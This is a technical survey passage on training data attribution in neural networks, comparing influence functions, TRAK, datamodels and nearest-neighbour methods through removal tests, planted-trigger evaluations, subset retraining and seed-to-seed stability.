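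In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) measured how neighbours affect accuracy on a whole test set. They trained BERT on 1,666 sentence pairs and identified the pairs that appeared most often among the 16 nearest neighbours of other examples. Removing the top 10% and retraining reduced accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for random removals, averaged over three seeds. This shows that frequently retrieved neighbours matter to the model's overall accuracy, but the experiment didn't test whether a query's own neighbours drive its prediction or compare neighbours with influence functions.

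A more recent test on images favours attribution methods over neighbours. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) took test images that a network classified correctly, removed the training examples with the same label that each method ranked highest, retrained, and counted how many of the test images the new network got wrong. Removing only same-label examples stops a method from doing well just by finding the right class. Of the existing methods, TRAK came closest to their new method on CIFAR-10, and influence functions with EK-FAC came closest on Fashion-MNIST. The last-layer neighbour search did worse than the closest existing method on each dataset. In *Datamodels*, by contrast, neighbours did better than last-layer influence functions, so the result seems to depend on how well the influence method approximates the Hessian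 and which layers it includes.

### Finding a planted cause

Removal tests are noisy, but researchers can also plant a known cause in the training data and check whether a method finds it. Tailor and colleagues did this by adding a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 50 per class, and labelling each with the next class. The trained network then misclassified almost every test image with the pattern. For each misclassified image, they counted how many of the 50 responsible training images were among the 50 that a method ranked highest.

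| Method | Responsible images found in the top 50 | Average of 1/rank of the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| Last-layer neighbours by cosine | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| Influence score with EK-FAC | 5.8% | 0.50 |
| TRAK | 0.9% | 0.19 |
| Gradient dot product | 1.0% | 0.22 |

Nearest neighbours found nearly all of the responsible training images. The network had learned to respond similarly to images with the pattern, so their last-layer representations were probably close together. Influence functions often ranked one responsible image near the top but missed most of the others.

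This is partly because the methods measure different things. The influence score estimates the effect of deleting one image, which should be small here because the network learns the same pattern from fifty images. The network also fits these images well, so their gradients are small. A method can therefore correctly predict the effect of removing a single image and still fail to find the group that caused the error.

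Planted rules can also give the opposite result. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) changed the labels of text messages to follow simple rules, such as "all French messages are spam". They measured what share of the messages in each explanation were ones the rule applied to, whether or not they followed it. In explanations of ten messages, the share was 82% for influence functions, 79% for datamodels and 30% for normalised influence scores.

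In a separate test on images of dogs and fish, the normalised scores selected the examples most similar to the query, with an average cosine of 0.68 for lists of ten, compared with 0.52 for ordinary influence functions. The normalised scores therefore came closest to a neighbour search on images but were the worst at finding the rule in text. Nematov and colleagues explain that the messages affected by the rule, especially the few that broke it, had a high loss, and normalisation gives less weight to high-loss examples.

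The two experiments are compatible if their results differ because of how well each model fitted the affected examples. The network fitted the images with the pattern almost perfectly, which favours nearest neighbours. The spam classifier fitted the messages affected by the rule less well, which favours unnormalised influence scores. Neither kind of planted cause is therefore a neutral test of which method is better.

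### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues used a stronger form of this design on language models. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one GPT-2-type model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentences that had the property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Unless chance variation between the two training runs explains the result, the removed sentences as a group must have made a difference for these queries.

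The models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical properties were:

- quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars", but not "there are all cars")
- reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", but not "herself")
- word order in questions that begin with words like "which"
- words like "anymore" that need a negative context

Filtering mostly worked, except for quantifiers after "there", probably because the filter missed some sentences. With 5.6 billion tokens, it reduced accuracy on words like "anymore" from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Facts were harder to isolate. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got only 261 right that the filtered model got wrong. In the other corpus, Common Corpus, there were 52 such facts.

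For each query, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version. They compared three ways of handling curvature: K-FAC, gradient similarity, and TrackStar, which uses the average product of compressed gradients. All three normalised the scores, which made them closer to a neighbour search than ordinary influence functions are. The baseline was BM25, the keyword search that Chang and colleagues also used.

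The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the target property, for the largest models:

| Property | Best influence method, at most | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% | lower |
| Question word order | 51% | about the same |
| Words like "anymore" | 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

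K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Using curvature therefore helped even when scores were normalised, whereas Pezeshkpour and colleagues' correlations had suggested it would not.

BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in a word like "himself". Subtracting one score from the other therefore amounts to searching for that word, and containing it is nearly the definition of the property. The subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. If the correct answer is France and the wrong one is Germany, BM25 ends up searching for sentences that contain "France", whether or not they mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct version alone, so its low score there is partly a result of the subtraction.

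BM25 did not perform as well as influence functions on every property, which suggests that influence functions do more than match words. Many of the sentences K-FAC retrieved that lacked the target property were still related to it. For the query "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could be evidence that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. About 30% of the retrieved sentences with a word like "anymore" had a different word of that kind from the one in the query.

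For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the examples in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact relates, and 19% mentioned both. In a separate breakdown, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalisation, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. Their high ranking looks more like an error in the scores than a sign of how the model learned the fact.

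The same five million sentences served as both the candidate pool and the curvature sample. That is at least five times as many as the EK-FAC studies described earlier used for curvature, so sampling noise in the curvature is unlikely to explain the low scores, though compressing the gradients might.

The pool matters more. If sentences average 25 tokens, five million of them make up about 2% of the largest corpus, and the tenth-ranked sentence in a random sample of that size would on average rank about 450th in the full corpus. The results for grammar therefore describe the top few hundred sentences better than the true top ten. For facts, the pool included every relevant sentence, so 35% is probably too high.

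Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the retrieved sentences had the right property, but they didn't remove those sentences and retrain. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* comes closer to such a test. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in that paper, removing the most influential sentences that a grammatical filter had not matched reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. At least some of the indirectly related sentences therefore seem to contribute to accuracy.

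### Failure, or a correct account of learning?

If influence functions choose mostly training examples that resemble the test example, the calculation may have failed. Strong damping, using only last-layer gradients, or searching only among nearest neighbours can each produce such a list, regardless of which examples the model learned from. But the list may also be correct, because similar examples tend to move a model's parameters in similar directions, and removing them should often change the prediction.

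Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, describe a case in which a similar training example clearly did cause an error. They used influence functions with the full Hessian to search for small sets of training examples whose removal would flip a logistic regression's prediction. The model had wrongly classified a film review that mentioned sex and drugs as negative. Removing one negative training review that also mentioned them reversed the prediction, although the two reviews had little else in common.

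In the same work, the search found such a set for 78% of film reviews when the features were word counts, and retraining confirmed nearly all of these sets. They averaged 151 examples, so a single similar training example rarely decides the prediction.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test of a known shortcut also supports the idea that neighbours can reveal what a model relies on. They studied sentence pairs that BERT wrongly classified as implying one another because the sentences shared many words. In the training pairs ranked first by cosine similarity in BERT's own features, an average of 56% of the words overlapped, compared with 55% for normalised influence scores, 43% for ordinary influence scores and 40% for random pairs. Cosine similarity in a general-purpose text model's features gave only 38%. Neighbours were therefore useful when similarity was measured in the features BERT had learned,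 and a reader might not see that similarity in the text.

Other results show that influence functions measure more than similarity. In the earlier tests by Barshan and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the examples that influence functions ranked highest had more effect than the most similar ones.

A researcher could tell the two readings apart by keeping the model fixed and improving the influence calculation with a larger pool, a larger curvature sample, less damping and more layers. If the overlap with last-layer neighbours falls steadily as the calculation improves, the shortcuts were producing much of the resemblance. If the overlap levels off at a high value, the resemblance is a property of the influence scores themselves, though retraining would still be needed to check that the scores are right.

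The removal tests described here don't hold similarity constant, and doing so would be the most informative change. For each query, a researcher could take the 200 nearest neighbours that share its label and pair up those at almost the same distance from the query. The example with the higher influence score in each pair would go into one group of 100, and the other example into a second group. The researcher would then remove each group separately, retrain with many seeds, and compare the results with those from removing 100 random examples of the same class.

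Suppose removing random examples lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.01. If removing either the high-influence neighbours or the other neighbours lowers it by 0.08, similar examples matter and the influence score adds no information beyond similarity. If removing the high-influence neighbours lowers it by 0.14 and removing the others lowers it by 0.02, the score identifies the neighbours that matter. If removing either group lowers it by only 0.01, the neighbours aren't responsible for the prediction, and an influence list made up of them would be wrong.

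## How do attributions from retraining on random subsets depend on subset size?

When researchers measure influence by retraining on random subsets, training examples with near-duplicates get more credit when the subsets are smaller. If two interchangeable images support a prediction, removing one from the full training set changes nothing, because the other remains. A random half of the data omits the other image half the time, so each image gets some credit. The best subset size therefore depends on how many training examples support the prediction.

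### Three methods that train on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define influence as the change in the probability that a newly trained network classifies the query correctly. For 50,000 training examples, measuring this by leaving out one at a time would take millions of training runs. They instead train a few thousand networks on random subsets $S$ and compare those that saw an example $z$ with those that didn't:

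$$\Pr[\text{correct on } q \mid z\in S]-\Pr[\text{correct on } q\mid z\notin S].$$

One set of networks is enough to estimate the influence of every training example on every query. With 4,000 networks, each trained on 70% of the data, about 2,800 are trained on any given example and 1,200 aren't. If 90% of the networks trained on the example and 60% of the others classify the query correctly, the estimated influence is 0.3. By Feldman and Zhang's error bound, the standard error is at most about 0.035.

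The 70% subset size was chosen as a compromise. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect, but leave fewer networks trained without the example. At 95%, only 200 of the 4,000 networks would be trained without it, and the bound on the standard error would rise to about 0.073.

Datamodels use a regression instead of a difference between two averages:

1. Choose the fraction $\alpha$ of the training data to keep, and draw many random subsets of that size.
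2. Train a network on each subset and record its margin on the query.
3. Write each subset as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every training example it contains.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from this list, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

If $f_j$ is the margin of the network trained on subset $S_j$, the regression solves

$$\min_{w}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f_j-w_0-\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}w_i\Big)^2+\beta\sum_i|w_i|,$$

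and the coefficient $w_i$ is the score of example $z_i$. For CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* used 300,000 networks at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.5 million at $\alpha=0.1$. At each of the four fractions tested, every image was present in at least 150,000 networks and absent from at least 150,000.

The datamodel regression gives the same scores as Feldman and Zhang's formula, up to a constant factor, if both use the same output and half-size subsets, with unlimited networks and no penalty. In practice, datamodels predict outputs better, perhaps because they use a penalty, more networks and margins, which contain more information than whether an answer was correct.

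TRAK needs far fewer networks because it calculates a form of influence score in each one and averages the results. For a single network, the score is

$$\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z).$$

Here $\phi$ is the gradient of the log-odds of the correct class, compressed by a random projection to a few thousand numbers. Each row of $\Phi$ is the compressed gradient for one training example, and $p_z$ is the network's probability for the correct label of $z$. Each network trains on a random subset, but the method computes gradients for the whole training set. TRAK therefore subsamples the retraining data without reducing the candidate pool or the curvature sample.

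Park and colleagues train on subsets mainly to deal with duplicates and other redundant data. Averaging leave-one-out estimates over random subsets approximates what Feldman and Zhang measure directly. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.271 with 20 networks, while datamodels reached 0.199 with 5,000. Datamodels can outperform TRAK, but only with many more networks.

Park and colleagues' ablations vary the number of networks but not the fraction of data each one sees, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of averaging comes from training on subsets and how much from averaging out chance differences between networks.

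*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors for models with fewer parameters than training examples. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot of error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projecting to too few dimensions can remove even that separation.

### Sharing credit among copies

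Suppose $c$ interchangeable copies of a training example support a prediction. Any one of them is enough to raise the network's output on the query by $E$, and further copies add nothing. Adding one copy to a random subset then matters only if the other $c-1$ are all absent. Each is absent with probability $1-\alpha$, so the average effect of adding one copy is

$$E\,(1-\alpha)^{c-1}.$$

Feldman and Zhang's formula and an unpenalised datamodel would both converge to this value for the output in question.

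| Copies | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.75$ | $\alpha=0.95$ | Leave-one-out, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $E$ | $E$ | $E$ | $E$ | $E$ |
| 2 | $0.90E$ | $0.50E$ | $0.25E$ | $0.05E$ | 0 |
| 5 | $0.66E$ | $0.06E$ | $0.004E$ | under $0.001E$ | 0 |
| 10 | $0.39E$ | $0.002E$ | under $0.001E$ | under $0.001E$ | 0 |

Smaller subsets can make a list of the most influential examples look more like a list of the query's nearest neighbours. Suppose a query has two near-duplicates in the training set with $E=1$, and an unrelated outlier has an effect of 0.2 whatever else is in the subset. At $\alpha=0.95$, the near-duplicates score 0.05 each and the outlier ranks first. At $\alpha=0.5$, they score 0.5 each and both rank above it.

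The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory, gives equal weight to every subset size. Averaging the formula over all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives $E/c$, so five copies get $0.2E$ each. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimate at half size as closely related to the Shapley value, but averaging over all subsets with equal probability gives the Banzhaf value instead, and five copies get only $0.06E$ each.

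The formula also indicates the subset size at which scores best predict the effect of removing a whole group. Removing all $c$ copies from the full training set lowers the output by $E$, while their scores add up to $cE(1-\alpha)^{c-1}$. This sum equals $E$ at $\alpha=0.5$ for two copies, 0.33 for five and 0.23 for ten. At other subset sizes the sum can be too high or too low. For example, it is $1.8E$ for two copies at $\alpha=0.1$, and $0.02E$ for ten copies at $\alpha=0.5$.

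In real training data, near-duplicates are not fully interchangeable, a second copy usually helps a little, and $E$ depends on what else the network has learned. In *Datamodels*, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 93% with all the training data, 90% with half and 72% with a tenth. A network trained on a tenth of the data may be too weak to benefit from a single copy.

If the prediction needs at least $t$ of the $c$ copies, adding one matters only when exactly $t-1$ of the others are present. The average effect is then

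$$E\binom{c-1}{t-1}\alpha^{t-1}(1-\alpha)^{c-t},$$

which is largest at $\alpha=(t-1)/(c-1)$. With ten copies, of which three are needed, each copy gets $0.07E$ at $\alpha=0.5$, $0.31E$ at 0.22 and $0.06E$ at 0.05. Shrinking the subsets raises the credit for copies only up to a point.

### Near-duplicates in image datasets

Results on real images are mixed, as this second formula would suggest. For one CIFAR-10 query in *Datamodels*, the scores from 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that the scores from 50% subsets missed. For some other queries, the reverse happened. These are individual examples, so they don't establish which subset size finds more near-duplicates overall.

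The researchers explain the difference by how many training images a prediction depends on. For a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky, a large subset nearly always contains enough similar pictures, so no single one seems to matter. Small subsets sometimes contain none of them, which reveals the group's effect. The prediction for an unusual picture may depend on only a few training images. Small subsets rarely contain those, so the regression can spread their effect over many other images.

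A simulation supports this account. The researchers fitted linear regressions to 125 examples with 150 yes-or-no features, each present in 10% to 50% of the examples. They estimated datamodels from a million random subsets and used them to predict the effect of removing every example with a given feature. Large subsets gave the best predictions for rare features, and smaller subsets did better for common ones. The sums for copies follow the same pattern.

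As subsets shrink, attributions therefore give more credit first to a handful of near-duplicates and then to larger groups that resemble the query more loosely, rather than simply favouring its closest neighbours. Counting how many of the listed examples are nearest neighbours at each $\alpha$ would test this without new datamodels, because the scores and the predictions of four million networks are public.

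Near-duplicates are common enough to matter. Human annotators saw CIFAR-10 test images alongside the training images with extreme datamodel scores. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that one of these training images showed the same scene. On a set of satellite photographs, the ten training images with the highest datamodel scores included nearby locations more often than the ten from a neighbour search in a pretrained network.

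Feldman and Zhang found a similar link between influence and resemblance using 70% subsets. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet in which including a training image raised the chance of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. When the increase was above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Most of the weaker pairs also looked very similar. This is good evidence that the most influential examples can be close neighbours because the network really learns from them.

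But these are resemblances between a training image and a test image, so they don't show what happens when the training set contains several copies. The selection rule excludes most such cases. At $\alpha=0.7$, three interchangeable copies can score at most 0.09 each, below the cut-off of 0.15. Feldman and Zhang also required each training image to have an influence of at least 0.25 on its own classification, and an image with one exact copy can reach at most 0.3.

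In CIFAR-100, 774 of the 888 test images in these pairs depended strongly on just one training image. Feldman and Zhang take this as support for their theory that networks have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones. The subset size and the cut-offs probably account for part of that result, and repeating the analysis with smaller subsets would show how much.

Their scores did carry over to the full training set. When they removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy. Half-size datamodels also predicted the effects of removing images from the full CIFAR-10 set, with a correlation of 0.96. That correlation is computed across many queries and very different numbers of removals, which makes a high value easier to reach.

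Park and colleagues tested a change in subset size more directly. They computed TRAK scores from networks trained on half of CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, and used them to predict the outputs of networks trained on 75%. The scores were still useful, though somewhat less accurate than for networks trained on half the data, and they did best on mostly the same queries. However, scores computed at 75% could still rank different training images highest.

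Attribution by retraining on subsets works only if the omitted examples are left out of the whole training process. Feldman and Zhang tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. With 70% of the data, these models reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for networks retrained from scratch, because the earlier layers had already learned from the omitted images. The shortcut identified only 38 memorised training images, while full retraining identified 18,099. Most of the influential pairs the shortcut found showed no visual similarity.

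### Simulating the subsets in a language model

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is out of the question, so Dagli and colleagues simulate the effect of each subset. Their method, STRIDE, keeps the trained model fixed and learns a small "steering operator" for each of $K$ random subsets. The operator shifts the model's output scores for the next token:

$$\tilde o_k(x)=o_x+B(h_x)\,a_k.$$

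For a text $x$, $o_x$ is the original output and $h_x$ is the model's internal activation. All subsets share the small network $B$, but each subset $k$ has its own matrix $a_k$. Each operator is trained to make the text in its own subset more probable and to leave predictions on other text unchanged. A third loss term encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

For each query, STRIDE applies all the operators and records how much each one lowers the loss. It then looks for a short list of training examples that explains these changes:

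$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\beta\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $y$ contains the $K$ changes in loss and $M_{ki}$ is 1 if example $i$ is in subset $k$. This is essentially the datamodels regression with simulated outputs.

The method assumes that influence is additive and that few examples matter. If $k$ of $n$ examples matter, the theory requires on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ subsets. For 50 examples out of 11.4 million, this is about 617. Dagli and colleagues use 1,000 subsets in their largest experiment. If 1,000 examples mattered, this would be about 9,300, so the theory supports the scores only for predictions that depend on very few examples.

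Copies also violate the additivity assumption. If two copies support a prediction, removing either one alone has no effect but removing both has effect $E$, so no pair of additive scores can reproduce all three results.

The operators also only roughly approximate retraining. The method uses no retrained models, although Dagli and colleagues' introduction describes the operators as fitted to the results of retraining. Each operator adds emphasis to one subset in a model that has already learned from all the data. The other copies of an example are never absent, so the formula for sharing credit among copies probably doesn't apply to STRIDE.

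Even so, its scores predicted the outputs of retrained models better than the alternatives in most tests:

| Training data | LDS, STRIDE | LDS, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 286 million parameters | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| Pretraining, 1.38 billion parameters | 0.167 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 0.243 | 0.226 |
| Fine-tuning, Tulu | 0.161 | 0.151 |
| Fine-tuning, FLAN | 0.193 | 0.211 |
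| Fine-tuning, SafeRLHF | 0.400 | 0.461 |

The best other method for the 1.38-billion-parameter model was a similarity search with a general-purpose text encoder. In the other five rows, the best other method was AirRep, which trains a text encoder specifically for attribution. AirRep was too slow to finish on the largest model. It would have taken an estimated 116 hours, compared with about ten for STRIDE. The SafeRLHF result is the least reliable because it is based on ranking only five subsets per query.

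### What full-data scores can predict about half-size training sets

The LDS usually tests attribution scores on models trained on random halves of the data, but an influence function describes a tiny change to a model trained on all of it. Influence functions can still work here because halving the weight of every training example doesn't change which parameters minimise the average loss. The full-data model is therefore also the solution for an "average" half-size training set, and influence scores estimate how the output changes when a particular half differs from that average.

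The estimate is accurate if many examples support whatever the model has learned. If 1,000 examples support it, a random half contains about 500, give or take 16, so the number varies little between subsets. If only two copies of an example support it, a random half may contain neither, one or both, and the effect is far from linear.

Suppose a model's output on a query is $\theta_1+\theta_2$. Example $a$ trains only $\theta_1$, and two identical examples train only $\theta_2$. Each example has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and each parameter has a fixed penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$. With $m$ relevant examples, a parameter settles at $m/(m+0.1)$, which is 0 for none, 0.909 for one and 0.952 for two. The scores below give the fall in output attributed to removing an example:

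| Method | Example $a$ | Each copy | Both copies, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function on the full data | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Exact leave-one-out effect | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Influence function averaged over half-size subsets containing the example | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Average effect in half-size subsets | 0.909 | 0.476 | 0.952 |

Training on a subset that contains both copies but not $a$ gives a higher output (0.952) than training on a subset of the same size that contains $a$ but neither copy (0.909), when the rest of each subset consists of irrelevant examples. The full-data influence function and the exact leave-one-out effect both predict the wrong order. Averaging influence functions over half-size subsets corrects it, which is the benefit that Park and colleagues hoped to get from training on subsets.

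A more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect can therefore get a lower LDS. A low score may mean that the influence calculation is wrong, or that it correctly estimates an effect for the full training set that models trained on half the data don't measure.

Influence functions had an LDS of only 0.037 on CIFAR-10 in Park and colleagues' comparison. Subset size is unlikely to be the only reason for the low score, because the influence functions used only the last layer. TRAK's LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 when it used last-layer features instead of gradients from the whole network, even though both versions averaged over 100 networks.

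## How much of the instability comes from chance in training?

A network retrained on part of the data usually has a different random seed as well as a different training set, and a new seed alone can change the attributions. Suppose the scores from a network trained on all the data correlate at 0.3 with those from a network trained on half of it. If the scores from two networks trained on all the data with different seeds also correlate at 0.3, there is no evidence that halving the data affected the scores. If the correlation between seeds is 0.9, most of the change probably comes from the smaller training set.

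Changing only the candidate pool or the curvature sample doesn't require training a new network, so the training seed can stay fixed. But the result may not hold for a network trained with a different seed, and a study that uses only one seed can't show whether it does.

### Scores from networks that differ only by chance

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured the effect of chance directly. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images of 0s and 1s, and on about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B from a dataset called CoMNIST. They then compared pairs of networks that differed only in initialisation, data order or batch size. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with both networks and computed the correlation between the two lists. These are the averages for MNIST:

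| Method | New initialisation | New data order | New batch size | Top tenth in common, new initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 19% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Representer points | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 62% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 55% |

(Representer points multiply a training example's error by the similarity between its last-layer features and the query's.)

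Leave-one-out effects were almost as unstable as the influence scores meant to predict them. Measurements of these effects from two different initialisations were almost unrelated, so neither could be used as a standard for judging an attribution method.

The influence functions' top tenths shared 26% of their images, more than the 10% expected by chance, even though the correlation was close to zero. Changing signs could explain this. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images always get large scores, but the sign of each score is random in each run. Each run's top tenth then consists of the roughly 100 images with large positive scores. Two runs would share about half of these images, even though the correlation between their scores is zero.

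The exact Hessian may have caused such sign changes. With damping of 0.01, changing an eigenvalue from −0.009 to −0.011 changes its multiplier in the inverse from 1,000 to −1,000. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. Methods based on the GGN avoid this problem, so the correlation of 0.02 may not carry over to EK-FAC.

Their remedy was to average each score over several networks. If a network's scores consist of a part common to all networks plus independent noise, and two networks' scores have a correlation of $r$, then two averages over $k$ networks each have a correlation of

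$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

In one test, averaging over 20 networks raised the correlation on MNIST from 0.76 to 0.96 for gradient dot products and from 0.24 to 0.60 for leave-one-out effects, but for influence functions it stayed at about 0.01. If $r$ is 0.02, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.29 with 20 networks, and reaching 0.9 would take about 440. Even 440 may be too few, because a single network with an eigenvalue close to minus the damping can have scores large enough to dominate the average.

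Initialisation seems to matter more than data order. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested whether each training image's leave-one-out effect differed from zero by more than chance would explain. For a network trained on 150 MNIST images, the average p-value was 0.33 when they varied the initialisation and 0.03 when they varied only the composition of the batches. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no image had any effect, so 0.69 suggests that the test is not well calibrated, and the difference between the two sources of chance is more informative than the p-values.

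Nguyen and colleagues still found a few pairs of training and test images with effects well above the noise, and they recommend using attribution only for such pairs. Identifying these pairs requires training the model with several random seeds.

Data order can still matter a lot for an individual example. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the first two training images of one class and left the rest of the order unchanged. The image that originally came first scored high in that position and much lower when it came later.

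### Steady scores can be wrong

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard also tested whether the scores were useful. They added a small trigger to 100 MNIST training images of 0s and relabelled them as 1s, so that the network learned to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. They did the same with the letters, then checked whether each method's scores, averaged over 20 networks, gave the poisoned images more influence than clean ones.

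Every method passed on MNIST, but only TracIn and gradient cosine passed on the letters. The gradient cosine result contradicts Karthikeyan K and Søgaard's own claim that the three steadiest methods (representer points and the two gradient similarities) did worst. Representer points, which were among the steadiest methods but failed on the letters, are better evidence that a steady method can do badly.

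A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels gives identical lists for every seed because it doesn't use the network. Strong damping should also make influence scores steadier, since it moves them towards gradient similarity. So if a change in the method makes scores steadier, the researcher still has to check that they predict the effects of removing training examples.

### Predicting a distribution of trained models

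If every seed gives a different model, there are many leave-one-out effects for the same example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore consider all the models that training could produce. Let $P_D$ be the distribution over seeds of a model's output on the query after training on dataset $D$. The distributional influence of $z$ is

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is a chosen measure of difference. It can be the difference in means, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

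One of these measures can be zero when the others are not. Suppose the output is 0.5 in every run with $z$, but without $z$ it is 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. Removing $z$ leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance from 0 to 0.25, and the Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions is 0.5.

Two examples with the same average effect may not be equally important. Panda and colleagues compare one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Removing the first is safer for someone who will train once, but removing the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

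The distributional view also gives influence functions a better justification than the usual derivation, which assumes a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in the weight of $z$ would alter every training step. They prove that if the step sizes shrink suitably and training converges to a local minimum, the result converges to the influence formula, apart from a possible component in perfectly flat directions. For a trained model with parameters $\theta$,

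$$\theta+\frac1n H^{+}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

is then approximately a draw from the models that training without $z$ would produce. Here $H^{+}$ inverts the Hessian only in directions with curvature.

The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, but its other conditions are strict. The gradient of $z$ must have no component in flat directions, and the non-zero eigenvalues must not be arbitrarily small. The formula also describes only a small shift of each model around its own minimum. In the example where removing $z$ splits the outputs between 0 and 1, the formula would shift identical models by the same amount, so it couldn't predict the split.

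To test the idea on leave-one-out effects, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a network to predict the strength of concrete. They removed each of four training examples in turn and trained with 500 seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero in individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged both over hundreds of seeds. This supports their view that leave-one-out effects are noisy rather than unpredictable. The noise may also explain some of the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found. But the test covered only one query and four removals, and its predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions.

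Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran a larger experiment that did use influence functions, with EK-FAC. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and removed the 5,000 images whose removal should most reduce the validation loss. They tried choosing a separate set for each seed from that seed's own scores, and choosing one set for all ten seeds from the average scores. Both methods improved accuracy after retraining with the original seeds, but removing the shared set improved it more on average.

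If influence functions accurately predicted the effects for a particular seed, the separate sets should have done at least as well as the averaged scores. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the scores are better at predicting average effects than those for a particular seed. But averaging would also help if each network's scores were noisy estimates of that network's own effects, and the experiment can't rule this out.

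Influence functions were less successful at predicting changes in variance. In the benchmark by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, every method except unrolled differentiation fell short. In a separate MNIST experiment, however, influence functions found images whose removal reduced the variance.

### Why were the scores steadier in 2026?

A study from October 2026 seems to contradict the 2021 results. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, trained a small model that classifies the rows of a table after seeing labelled rows from the same table. Its training set was 5,000 synthetic classification tasks. They scored each task's influence on the model's performance on 22 real datasets, and measured the average rank correlation between repeated sets of scores:

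| Method | Stability of scores | Loss in performance, top 10% of tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.012 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.004 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | −0.002 |

Performance here is the area under the ROC curve, and removing random tasks lowered it by 0.004. Influence functions were both the steadiest method and the best at finding tasks that mattered, whereas in 2021 they had been less stable than gradient similarity. (The introduction to the 2026 paper gives slightly different stability figures from its table.)

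Several design differences could explain the higher stability. Bouadi and colleagues used an approximate inverse Hessian, which may have avoided the extreme values that an exact inverse can produce. They also scored whole tasks, averaging the gradient within each. Their query was average performance on 22 datasets instead of the loss on one image.

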